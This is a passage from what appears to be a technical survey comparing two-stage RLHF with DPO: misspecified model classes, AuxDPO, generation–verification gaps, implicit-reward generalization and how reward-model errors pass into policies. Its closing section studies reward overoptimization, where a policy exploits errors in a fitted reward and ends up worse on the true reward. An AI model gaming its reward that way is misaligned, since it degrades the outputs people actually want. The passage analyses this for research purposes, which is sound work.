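When both classes are adequate, both methods return the soft-optimal policy, as in the equivalence theorems.

When only the policy class is too small, two-stage RLHF is at least as good as DPO. Stage 1 still recovers the true reward, so stage 2 by definition returns the best policy in the class. DPO is limited to the same class, so it cannot do better. In the example it does worse because raters almost always prefer responses 1 and 2 to response 3. Raising response 1 above response 3 lowers response 2 below it by the same amount, which fits one set of comparisons better and the other worse. DPO's best compromise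 is to make all three equally likely. Stage 2 instead favors one of the two good responses and produces it 87% of the time, which cuts the probability of response 3 from 33% to 12%. This raises the score but greatly reduces variety, since the other good response falls to 1.6% even though raters like it just as much.

New comparisons do not necessarily help DPO here. Online DPO draws pairs from the current policy and has them labelled during training. Shi and colleagues test it with a sampling scheme called PILAF, which draws pairs more often when one response is strongly predicted to win. For such pairs, an error in the reward barely changes the predicted chance of winning, and the extra sampling compensates. When the implicit reward is already close to the true one, online DPO with PILAF approximately follows the gradient of J. In this example, the implicit reward cannot get close to the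 true one, and online DPO also stays at the uniform policy.

When only the reward class is too small, DPO is at least as good as two-stage RLHF, because it recovers the soft-optimal policy, which no other policy can beat. In the example, the best reward model gives all three responses the same score for the reason just described, so stage 2 returns the reference policy.

### When both classes are too small

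If the reward and policy classes are both too small but can represent the same rewards, two-stage RLHF and DPO still return the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can then beat both, using an example that changes the true rewards to 24, 12 and 0 and keeps both restrictions. In the offline data, every pair of responses is equally common. Raising response 1 lowers response 2 below response 3, but raters prefer response 2 to response 3, so those comparisons limit how far response 1 can rise. DPO and two-stage RLHF both stop when response 1 has a probability of 59%, with J ≈ 15.6.

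Online DPO starts from the same compromise, but as response 1 becomes more common, response 2 appears in fewer of the sampled pairs. Comparisons between responses 2 and 3 then have less weight in the loss, so the probability of response 1 can rise further. Training ends at the limit of the policy class, with response 1 at 87% and J ≈ 20.3, the best value any policy in the class can reach.

This is an existence result. With the earlier rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO would not have moved. The comparison is also uneven because online DPO receives labels for its own samples, while the reward model has labels only for the reference policy's samples. A developer willing to pay for those extra labels could use them to refit the reward model too.

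When the reward class and the policy class differ in size but both are too small, either method can produce the better policy. In one example by Shi and colleagues, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, β is 0.1, and the reward class contains a single reward, which wrongly ranks response 1 above response 3 and response 3 above response 2. DPO stays at the uniform policy, with J ≈ 0.667. Two-stage RLHF trains on the wrong reward and reaches 0.729, because favouring response 1 also takes some probability away from response 3. So a reward that fits the comparisons worse can produce a better policy.

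In another example, enlarging the reward class makes two-stage RLHF worse than DPO. The difference in J is only about 0.000005, so the example proves that this can happen, but it isn't evidence that the effect matters.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the method with the better reward performs better, counting DPO's implicit reward as its reward model. They show in an appendix that when the policy class can express every available reward, the best reward for training is the one with the smallest squared errors on responses from the policy it will produce. Maximum likelihood instead measures errors on the dataset, so the reward that best fits the comparisons is not necessarily the best one for training.

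### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues also tested the four cases on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers about safety. An existing reward model for harmlessness, also based on GPT-2-large, served as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks (the repeated layers of the network). To weaken the reward model, they replaced the true reward with one they trained themselves on safety comparisons, updating only the last block and the scalar output layer. They ran each experiment with three random seeds:

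| Policy | Reward model | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | True reward | RLHF, by more as rewards grew |
| First half frozen | True reward | RLHF |
| Fully trained | Weak | Online DPO |
| First half frozen | Weak | Online DPO |

The experiments in the first row multiply the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. In theory, the methods share an optimum here, but online DPO should follow the gradient of J less closely when reward differences are large.

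The outcomes agree with the theory, but the tests cover only particular versions of DPO and RLHF. The DPO runs use online DPO, with exact winning probabilities computed from the true reward for every pair. The RLHF runs minimize (Δ − Δ_π)² by direct regression on pairs from the policy, which the team chose over PPO for stability. In the first two rows, both methods therefore use the same reward on the policy's own samples and differ only in the loss. In the last two rows, online DPO learns from the true reward while RLHF learns from a less accurate approximation of it, so online DPO's advantage is unsurprising. The weak reward model's errors also come partly from limited data, not just from its frozen layers.

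### A policy that gets worse than its starting point

DPO fails only mildly in the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, since the policy stays where it started. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that this kind of example depends on symmetric rewards. They construct an example in which DPO lowers the expected reward and reverses the raters' preferences, even with unlimited data and exact optimization.

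There are again three responses, now with true rewards (2, 3, 1), so response 2 is the best. The reference policy is uniform and has an expected reward of 2. The policy has one parameter:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^{−θ}, 1)/(1 + e^θ + e^{−θ}).

At θ = 0 it equals the reference. Its implicit reward is (βθ, −βθ, 0) up to a constant, so any gain for response 1 relative to response 3 is an equal loss for response 2. No value of θ can reproduce the true differences:

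| Pair | True difference | Implicit difference | Value of βθ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 3 | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| 2 minus 3 | 2 | −βθ | −2 |
| 1 minus 2 | −1 | 2βθ | −1/2 |

If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO fits that pair and sets θ close to 1/β. Because θ is positive, the policy favours response 1 over response 2, although raters prefer response 2.

For the two-stage method, suppose that stage 1 has recovered the true reward. When β is large, the policy stays near the reference, and we can approximate J for small θ. Let f = (1, −1, 0) be the effect of θ on the logits. The expected reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of f with the reward under the uniform distribution, which is (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3. The KL divergence is about half the variance of f times θ², which is θ²/3. So

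J(θ) ≈ 2 − θ/3 − βθ²/3,

and the maximum is at θ = −1/(2β). This policy moves towards response 2, as it should. For β = 10:

| Policy | θ | Probabilities | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.1 | (0.367, 0.301, 0.332) | 1.97 |
| Two-stage RLHF | −0.05 | (0.317, 0.350, 0.333) | 2.02 |

The changes are small because the penalty is strong. If the policy class contains the reference policy, stage 2 with the true reward never reduces the expected reward below the reference's, a guarantee that DPO lacks. This holds because the stage 2 solution must have a J at least as high as the reference's, and the reference's KL penalty is zero.

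### Why the comparison counts matter

Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO, like stage 1, is a forward KL projection (they call it a reverse projection) weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair. The weights matter here because the class does not contain the true reward. In the example, the three pairs require values of 1, −2 and −1/2 for βθ, and DPO can end anywhere between −2 and 1, depending on how many times each pair is compared.

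In the two-stage method, the counts do not affect stage 1 if its reward class contains the true reward and the comparisons connect all three responses. Stage 2 then weights pairs by how often the policy produces them, and the dataset plays no further part. Near a uniform reference, this means minimizing the unweighted sum

(βθ − 1)² + (−βθ − 2)² + (2βθ + 1)²,

which gives βθ = −1/2 again.

The reversal requires quite an unbalanced dataset. If the other two pairs are equally common, θ becomes positive only when comparisons between responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data. Independent samples from a uniform reference would make all pairs equally common, and DPO would then give βθ ≈ −0.43, close to the two-stage answer. The failure therefore requires comparisons that were selected in another way or came from other models. It can occur even if raters compare every pair many times,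 as long as the proportions stay unbalanced. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) stressed that this dependence on the data makes such failures hard to anticipate.

### AuxDPO

To repair DPO, Gopalan and colleagues first ask which changes to the reward leave the stage 2 solution unchanged. For large β and a single prompt, adding δ(y) to the reward of each response changes nothing if

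E_{y∼π_ref}[δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0.

Such a change has no effect on the policy because the policy's parameters cannot respond to it. AuxDPO adds a change of this kind, as auxiliary variables δ, to the implicit reward in the DPO loss and fits δ and the policy together. δ accounts for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so fitting that part no longer distorts the policy. After training, one discards δ and keeps the policy.

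In the example, the condition becomes δ(1) = δ(2). With δ = (a, a, 0), the model's reward is (βθ + a, −βθ + a, 0). Subtracting 1 from each value of the true reward gives (1, 2, 0). Solving βθ + a = 1 and −βθ + a = 2 gives a = 3/2 and βθ = −1/2. These values fit all three pairs exactly, so the counts no longer affect the solution, and θ is the large-β solution of stage 2.

Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of every other pair. DPO gave θ = 0.40 and an expected reward of 1.90, while AuxDPO gave θ = −0.50 and 2.20. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave θ = −0.43 and AuxDPO again gave −0.50. These values match β = 1, which is not large. At that value, the exact stage 2 solution is θ ≈ −1.0, with an expected reward of 2.42. AuxDPO therefore gives θ the correct sign but only about half the magnitude that two-stage training would.

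The language-model experiments used training data from either UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset, or part of the benchmark itself. Accuracy was measured as how often the model scored the better answer above the worse one. AuxDPO was more accurate than DPO in all 12 comparisons, across two benchmarks and three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The differences were largest after training on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench 2, a set of hard comparisons, the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO, relative to the base model.

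A model can rank answers correctly and still write poor ones. Wills and colleagues point out that DPO can make a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one while both become less likely. Scores for generated answers are therefore more informative than ranking accuracy. Before preference training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on questions from the test's own subjects, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

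It is less clear whether these gains come from the mechanism in the theory. The theory allows a δ for every possible response, but in practice there is one only for each response in the dataset. Each batch for the 8-billion-parameter model has four comparisons and therefore eight auxiliary variables, each with a gradient of 8 billion entries. These eight gradients are almost certainly linearly independent. If so, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. The implementation avoids this by penalizing violations of the condition instead of forbidding them and by adding a small term that keeps δ away from zero.

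In a separate experiment, the team varied how much of the network they trained. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block or a small adapter within it, which fits the idea that the restricted policy class is the problem. But they did not compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF on language models, so the results do not show whether it reaches the policy it was designed to imitate. AuxDPO also needs more memory than DPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, most GPUs reserved 81 GiB each with AuxDPO and 26 GiB with DPO.

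### When the reward model is the weaker part

The three-response example favours two-stage RLHF because it restricts only the policy. Suppose instead that the policy can be any distribution but the reward model must have the form (c, −c, 0). With the same unbalanced data, stage 1 fits the pair of responses 1 and 3 and returns c ≈ 1. Stage 2 optimizes this reward and produces the same policy that DPO produced before, with an expected reward of 1.97 at β = 10. DPO now fits all three pairs and reaches 2.07. If both models have the restriction, both methods produce the same error.

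Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear rewards. Their bound for two-stage RLHF includes an approximation error that neither collecting more comparisons nor changing β removes. For DPO, the corresponding error is at most a constant times β KL(π_θ, π*), where π_θ is the best available policy and π* is the soft-optimal one. They argue that lowering β as the dataset grows can shrink this error, provided that the KL divergence stays bounded.

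The bound depends heavily on that condition. By the identity for J, π_θ falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π_θ, π*). If the divergence stays bounded as β falls toward zero, the policy class can therefore come arbitrarily close to the best achievable result. The bound thus applies to a weak reward model combined with an adequate policy, the case in which Shi and colleagues favour DPO.

Shi and colleagues interpret earlier experiments in the same way. They cite two 2024 comparisons, by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, in which RLHF with a perfect reward signal or a good reward model beat DPO. But DPO did better than PPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a relatively weak reward model based on GPT-2-large. None of these experiments varied the capacity of the two classes separately, so they are consistent with the theory but do not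 test it.

It is also hard to tell in advance which model is weaker. The policy has the harder task, because its next-token probabilities have to reflect soft values and not just the reward. Shi and colleagues therefore expect a policy to be misspecified more easily than a reward model of the same size. But the two models can differ greatly in size. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model only 6 billion, so the reward model might have been the weaker one.

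## Why two stages often beat one in practice

Unequal capacity cannot explain every case in which two-stage RLHF beats DPO. Swamy and colleagues gave both methods the same starting checkpoint, comparisons and training algorithm, so the equivalence theorems should have nearly applied, but the two-stage models still performed clearly better.

### One training algorithm for both methods

The team used the TL;DR summarization data and Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 example summaries. From that checkpoint they trained one policy with ordinary, offline DPO on 92,900 human comparisons. They also trained a reward model from the same checkpoint and comparisons.

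For the second stage, the team used online DPO instead of PPO so that differences between optimizers could not affect the result. The starting policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o then judged the finished models' summaries of 600 test posts. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

Online DPO beat offline DPO when both started from the supervised model and took the same number of gradient steps. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the human comparisons did, without new human labels. Online DPO's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher as the fraction of comparisons used for training shrank.

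The two methods still differed in more than the source of their text. The best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more in quality than a typical pair in the human data, and the reward model's labels lack the raters' random inconsistency. The loss also treats the reward model's ranking as certain, whereas an exact second stage would use the sizes of the reward differences. In the online runs, the team multiplied the logits by 10 to match the low sampling temperature. When online DPO started from the offline DPO policy, it also used that policy as its reference, so it could move further from the supervised model in total. The experiment therefore compares two practical recipes rather than the exact optima in the theorems.

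To check that the online models were not just exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments, Swamy and colleagues also computed their combined objective, which adds the fit to the data and the KL penalty. A round of online DPO starting from the offline policy improved this objective too. The improvement does not contradict the theorems, because neither method's exact solution generally minimizes that sum.

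### Five rival explanations

Two stages may work better because feedback on a policy's own responses is more useful than feedback on other text, as Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024 after rejecting several other explanations. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not identify a mechanism, since the reward model's labels add no information about people's preferences. The samples are unnecessary in principle, because one could compute the soft-optimal policy by working backwards through the soft Bellman equations. But they might still make the existing information easier to use.

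Xu and colleagues have argued that offline training faces a harder optimization problem. It is hard to see why this would be true with the same optimizer and the same number of examples, unless redundant examples reduce the computation needed to find a good policy. In that case, more of them should help. In one experiment, adding the prompts from the supervised dataset nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate. This is evidence that the benefit does not keep growing with the number of samples, but the original set may already have provided all of it.

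Another possible explanation is that offline methods are worse at keeping the policy close to the reference. Song and colleagues proved that they need better coverage to do so. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap, SimPO performs well with no reference at all, and online methods also do better on tasks where staying close to the reference has little value. They also note that both of their own methods used the same regularizer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The DPO loss depends only on the responses in its training pairs, so the same formula can be much better at keeping a policy close to the reference when those pairs come from the policy itself.

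Reward models might also make better use of varied data. The human comparisons include summaries from many models, so to test this, the team built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online DPO again improved the offline DPO policy, but when started from the supervised model, it now only roughly matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising because the online method was only relabeling the same kind of samples with a less direct judge. But the gap between online and offline DPO from the supervised model disappeared even though summaries were no harder to judge than before. This suggests that the source of the comparisons, the noise in their labels, or both explain part of the original gap.

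The remaining candidate explanation is generalization. If reward models judge unfamiliar text better than policies do, stage 2 can use that ability. To test this, the team compared three kinds of reward model of the same size: the usual network with a scalar output, the implicit reward of a DPO policy, and log π without a reference. On held-out human comparisons, the scalar model did best, followed by log π and then the DPO reward.

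Each model was then used for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the models' ranking in this test came to match their ranking on the held-out comparisons exactly, so the models that were more accurate on familiar samples also chose better among new ones. This makes the observation more credible but does not establish its cause, since all three models used the same checkpoint and data.

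### Why a reward might need less data than a policy

Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is easier than producing a good one. Their explanation has three premises.

1. The reward is a simpler function than its soft-optimal policy. In a maze, for example, a judge needs to check only whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to know which way to turn in every cell.
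2. Training can learn simpler functions from fewer examples, even when the network could represent complicated ones.
3. Stage 2 turns the fitted reward into its soft-optimal policy, or something close to it, and makes no further choices that need human data.

If all three hold, stage 1 finds a simple reward, and the two-stage procedure searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search among all policies.

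Results from best-of-N sampling support the first premise. At selecting summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries does not require a large model, but the results do not measure how large a policy would have to be to write equally good ones.

Swamy and colleagues base the second premise on the observation that large networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions that fit the data. Their argument does not depend on which of several proposed explanations for this tendency is right. The usual statistical argument, that a smaller class of functions needs fewer examples, does not apply because isomorphic reward and policy classes are the same size. Direct policy training may also tend to find simple functions, but a simple policy need not be optimal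 for any simple reward.

Computing the reward from a policy takes only a logarithm, but finding the policy from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO has to learn the solution to that problem directly from the comparisons.

### Maximum likelihood over fewer policies

Theorem 3.1 states the third premise precisely for β = 1 and plain entropy regularization. Let R_sim be any subset of the rewards, and let Π(R_sim) be the set of policies that stage 2 would return for rewards in R_sim. Suppose the policy class contains the soft-optimal policy for the best-fitting reward in R_sim, and R_sim contains log π, where π is the best-fitting policy in Π(R_sim). Then two-stage training on R_sim returns π.

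The two-stage policy belongs to Π(R_sim), and its log probabilities equal the best reward in R_sim up to a constant, so it fits the comparisons exactly as well as that reward does. No other policy in Π(R_sim) can fit better, because its log probabilities would then be a reward in R_sim that fits better than the best one.

In the running example, suppose a reward counts as simple if it rises by the same amount θ from A to B and from B to C. Maximum likelihood gives θ ≈ 0.89, and the soft-optimal policy is about (0.11, 0.26, 0.63). Fitting a policy of the form (1, e^θ, e^{2θ})/Z directly gives the same answer. Both methods estimate one number from the data instead of two. The fit is slightly worse, since this reward gives B a 71% chance of beating A instead of 67%.

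The theorem holds for any subset, including a badly chosen one. It does not show that training finds simple rewards or that narrowing the search improves the policy. It also does not provide another way to impose the restriction on DPO, because nobody knows how to describe Π(R_sim) for a language model without first learning a reward.

### Two tasks where the advantage should disappear

A good explanation should also predict when two stages stop helping. Swamy and colleagues tried two ways of removing the gap between judging and producing.

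The first experiment shortened the task to two-word summaries, with at most five tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o generated the candidate summaries and chose the winners. If a response were a single token, its probability would follow directly from its reward, with no later tokens to plan for. Online DPO raised the win rate of the offline DPO policy by only about one percentage point.

The other test used a reward that was harder to learn, ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the generated one in the same order. A judge has to know the reference summary to compute it, and a judge who knows that summary could write it down. Online DPO did no better than offline DPO here. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached the highest possible score.

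Both results match the prediction, but each has another plausible cause. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset covers a larger share of them, and an explanation based on coverage also predicts a smaller gap. Twenty-five short samples at a low temperature may also include many near-duplicates, leaving the reward model few distinct summaries to rank. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model has no access to the reference summary of a new post, so it may have been too inaccurate to improve the policy, regardless of whether writing a good summary is as easy as judging one.

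The constant gap of 10 to 12 points also provides little support. If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the policy completely. Swamy and colleagues reply that summarization may need far more data than they had, and that stage 1 may learn more complicated rewards as the dataset grows. That is possible, but a shrinking gap would have fitted their explanation equally well.

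Most of the support is correlational. No experiment directly measured the complexity of a reward or a policy, or varied it while holding coverage and label noise fixed. All the tests use summaries of the same kind of posts, and GPT-4o graded most of them and sometimes supplied the training labels too. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. They predict that two-stage training will have a larger advantage in long conversations and agent tasks, which require more planning.

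### A sparse reward with a dense policy

Shi and colleagues construct a case where learning a reward provably takes fewer comparisons than learning a policy. A response has two tokens, a and b, and the reward is a weighted sum of their features. The reward is sparse, meaning that only k of the first token's d features affect it, where k is much smaller than d.

For the first token, the policy has to learn the sum of the token's own reward and the soft value of what may follow, which need not be sparse. Suppose that β = 1, that there are four possible first words, and that a good second word adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to the reward. Only the first word W1 has a reward of its own:

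| First word | Own reward | Chance that the reference continues with a good word | Soft value of the continuation | Sum the policy must learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| W2 | 0 | 25% | ln 2 | 0.69 |
| W3 | 0 | 50% | ln 3 | 1.10 |
| W4 | 0 | 100% | ln 5 | 1.61 |

With one feature for each first word, a single nonzero weight describes the reward. The last column needs four nonzero weights, or at least three after subtracting a constant from all of them. Every weight in that column depends on the reference policy, even though raters care about only one of the four words. Shi and colleagues call this the curse of the value function.

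Error here is the mean squared error in reward differences over the pairs in the dataset, and the weights for the second token are assumed to be known. If only k of d features matter, a method that searches for the best k features reduces the reward model's error to the order of k log d / n with n comparisons. For DPO's implicit reward, no estimator can do better than the order of d/n once n is at least about d². If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, so the reward model needs roughly a fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO for the same accuracy, ignoring constants.

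The proof relies on searching for the best set of features, which is generally infeasible. There are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000. Shi and colleagues also analyze a feasible method, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, but its guarantee is only on the order of √(k log d / n). In the example, this is about 0.008 at a million comparisons, where DPO's lower bound begins to apply, while d/n is 0.001. The theorem therefore does not prove that the feasible method is better than DPO, though the method may do better than its guarantee.

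The size of any advantage also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If d is 4,096 features and k is 5% of them, k log d is about 1,700, so the theoretical advantage is only a factor of about 2.4. The advantage disappears if the policy chooses a whole response at once with probability proportional to π_ref exp(θ·ψ(y)), where ψ(y) lists the response's features, because the reward and policy then share the same weights θ.

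To test the prediction, the team fitted GPT-2-large to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with DPO and once as an ordinary reward model, using labels for general quality and for safety. As the number of comparisons fell, the ordinary reward model pulled ahead of DPO on both kinds of label. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not check whether sparsity was the reason.

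Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, use the separation to motivate learning a reward first, but stress that the strongest separation results depend on stylized constructions. Their method scores candidate responses with a reward model and trains the policy towards a distribution that favours high scores. On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, it ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, against 52.4% for DPO. Both figures are close to chance, and the comparison covers only one model and one dataset.

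### Why implicit rewards misjudge paraphrases

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues for a different explanation, that the implicit reward is weaker because it relies too heavily on the particular words in its training data.

Suppose that raters prefer the answer "Yes" to "No", that each answer is one token, and that training changes only the output layer of the policy. Training raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". The logits of "Certainly" and "Never" stay the same, and the normalizer changes both of their log probabilities by the same amount. The implicit reward of "Certainly" therefore never rises above that of "Never", however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50%.

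An ordinary reward model instead scores the hidden state h of the complete response. A training step on y⁺ and y⁻ changes the reward of another response ȳ in proportion to

h(ȳ) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)).

When training raises the reward for "Yes", it also raises the reward for "Certainly" if the network represents the two words similarly. With longer responses, the implicit reward for an equivalent phrasing can fall when it should rise, because the probabilities of alternative words must sum to one, so making one phrasing more likely can make another less likely.

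In a simple experiment, models learned to prefer four statements of agreement to four statements of disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model still got everything right, while the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. The team then trained both kinds on real preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

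| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

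The ordinary reward model did much better than the implicit reward when the content stayed similar but the wording changed. On unfamiliar subjects the implicit reward did as well or better, so ordinary reward models do not generalize better in every respect. The researchers do not explain the implicit reward's 10-point lead on mathematics and code.

Another experiment used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether implicit rewards are less accurate because the model has to learn to generate correct answers. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. It is easy to check but generally hard to find. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned to distinguish valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy through its implicit reward, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, even though it could not generate a single valid cycle.

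This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. To score correct answers higher by a margin δ, a policy needs to multiply their probability by at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.05, that is a factor of about 5 × 10⁸. If the reference produces correct answers with probability 10⁻²⁰, the trained policy still produces them with probability at most about 5 × 10⁻¹².

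Razin and colleagues conclude that the generation–verification gap does not explain the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reward model, though it may still contribute to the difference between the trained policies. This rules out one version of Swamy and colleagues' argument, but perhaps not the version based on soft values. A complicated soft Q function makes a policy hard to learn, but a problem can be hard to solve without producing a complicated soft Q function. For example, when correct answers are extremely rare under the reference policy, the soft value of most prefixes is close to that of certain failure. The soft-optimal policy then needs little planning and can change its probabilities mainly near the end of the answer, where the task resembles checking.

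Razin and colleagues also criticize the sparse-reward construction for using a nonstandard form of reward model and an estimation method tailored to the true reward. Their own theorem assumes fixed hidden states and one-token answers, but they also found the predicted weakness when they trained whole networks on ordinary responses. If DPO policies share this weakness, stage 2 could help by letting a reward model that recognizes paraphrases score wordings that never appeared in the comparisons.

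### Models that judge their own answers

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests, without human comparisons, the gap between a model's ability to judge responses and its ability to produce them. It defines the gap through best-of-N sampling. A model has a gap if, for some N, the response it selects from N of its own is better on average than a single response.

In a test on short fiction, with GPT-5.2 as the external judge, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters both selected stories that beat a single draw more than half the time, even with N = 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model at every N. However, the test is easy to pass, because choosing at random would give no advantage and any model that judges slightly better than chance would show one. The result shows that the models' judgments contain useful information,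 but not that judging takes less data to learn.

A model can also learn from these judgments. Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a frozen copy of the model to compare pairs of stories and adding a new criterion every 100 steps. Training remained useful beyond 1,000 steps, and people preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. With a fixed list of criteria, the training reward kept rising but the stories did not consistently improve.

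Results on mathematics show how much depends on the judge. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on problems without reference answers. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The table shows the model's average score on five mathematics competitions:

| Judge during training | Average score |
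|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| The same 1.7B model, prompted to judge | 38.8% |
| The same 1.7B model, trained to judge its own answers | 37.8% |
| A 32B model, prompted to judge | 41.9% |
| A 32B model, trained to judge the small model's answers | 43.4% |

The small model gained 3.6 points from its own judgments, so it was somewhat better at judging answers than at solving problems. Training it as a judge added no further gain and hardly improved its accuracy at recognizing correct answers. The same training raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter judge by about 10%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the best results require a judge considerably more capable than the policy. But a larger judge also contains information that the policy lacks, and a still larger model had labelled this judge's training data. Its advantage therefore differs from the one in the summarization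 experiments, where the reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons.

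## How errors in the reward pass into the policy

Stage 1 estimates the reward, and stage 2 optimizes that estimate as if it were exact. In the running example, the 95% interval for C's reward lead over A, based on the 240 comparisons, is 1.32 to 2.27. At β = 0.5, the soft-optimal policy would favour C over A by 2.3 to 1 at the lower end of this interval and by 16 to 1 at the upper end. Stage 2 uses only the point estimate, ln 6 ≈ 1.79, which gives odds of 6 to 1.

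Suppose the fitted reward of one response is too high by e and every other reward is correct. The response's weight in the soft-optimal formula becomes

π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) + e)/β) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) · exp(e/β).

An error e in the reward for one response multiplies that response's unnormalized probability, and its odds relative to every other response, by exp(e/β). An error shared by all responses to a prompt cancels, as the constant c(x) does, so it doesn't affect the policy.

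To see how much damage one error can do, add a fourth response, D, to the running example. The reference produces D with probability 0.001, and the probabilities of A, B and C shrink slightly to 0.5994, 0.2997 and 0.0999. D is as bad as A, with a true reward of 0, but no rater ever judged it and the reward model gives it a 5. The other three rewards are correct:

| β | Probability of D | Fitted reward | True reward | KL(π, π_ref) |
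|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 4.28 | 0.27 | 5.25 |

At β = 1, training still improves the policy. At β = 0.5, the policy answers D four times out of five and is worse than the reference, although its fitted reward is the highest in the table. If the fitted reward for D had been correct, the true reward at β = 0.5 would have been 1.35.

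Held-out comparisons would hardly reveal the error, because fewer than 0.4% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference include D. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a poor response gets the highest reward. The starting model produces that response 2% of the time, yet reward and quality are positively correlated in its output. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the misspecification decision-dependent, because changing the policy changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

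### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further optimization of a fitted reward lowers the true reward. In the example, it begins at about β = 0.85, where the true reward peaks at 0.79. According to Lambert, it can appear in language models as repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, or readable mathematical reasoning with a badly wrong answer.

Measuring it requires the true reward, and human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score. With d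 for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-N sampling: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000, and its predictions held up when they tested it at N = 60,000.

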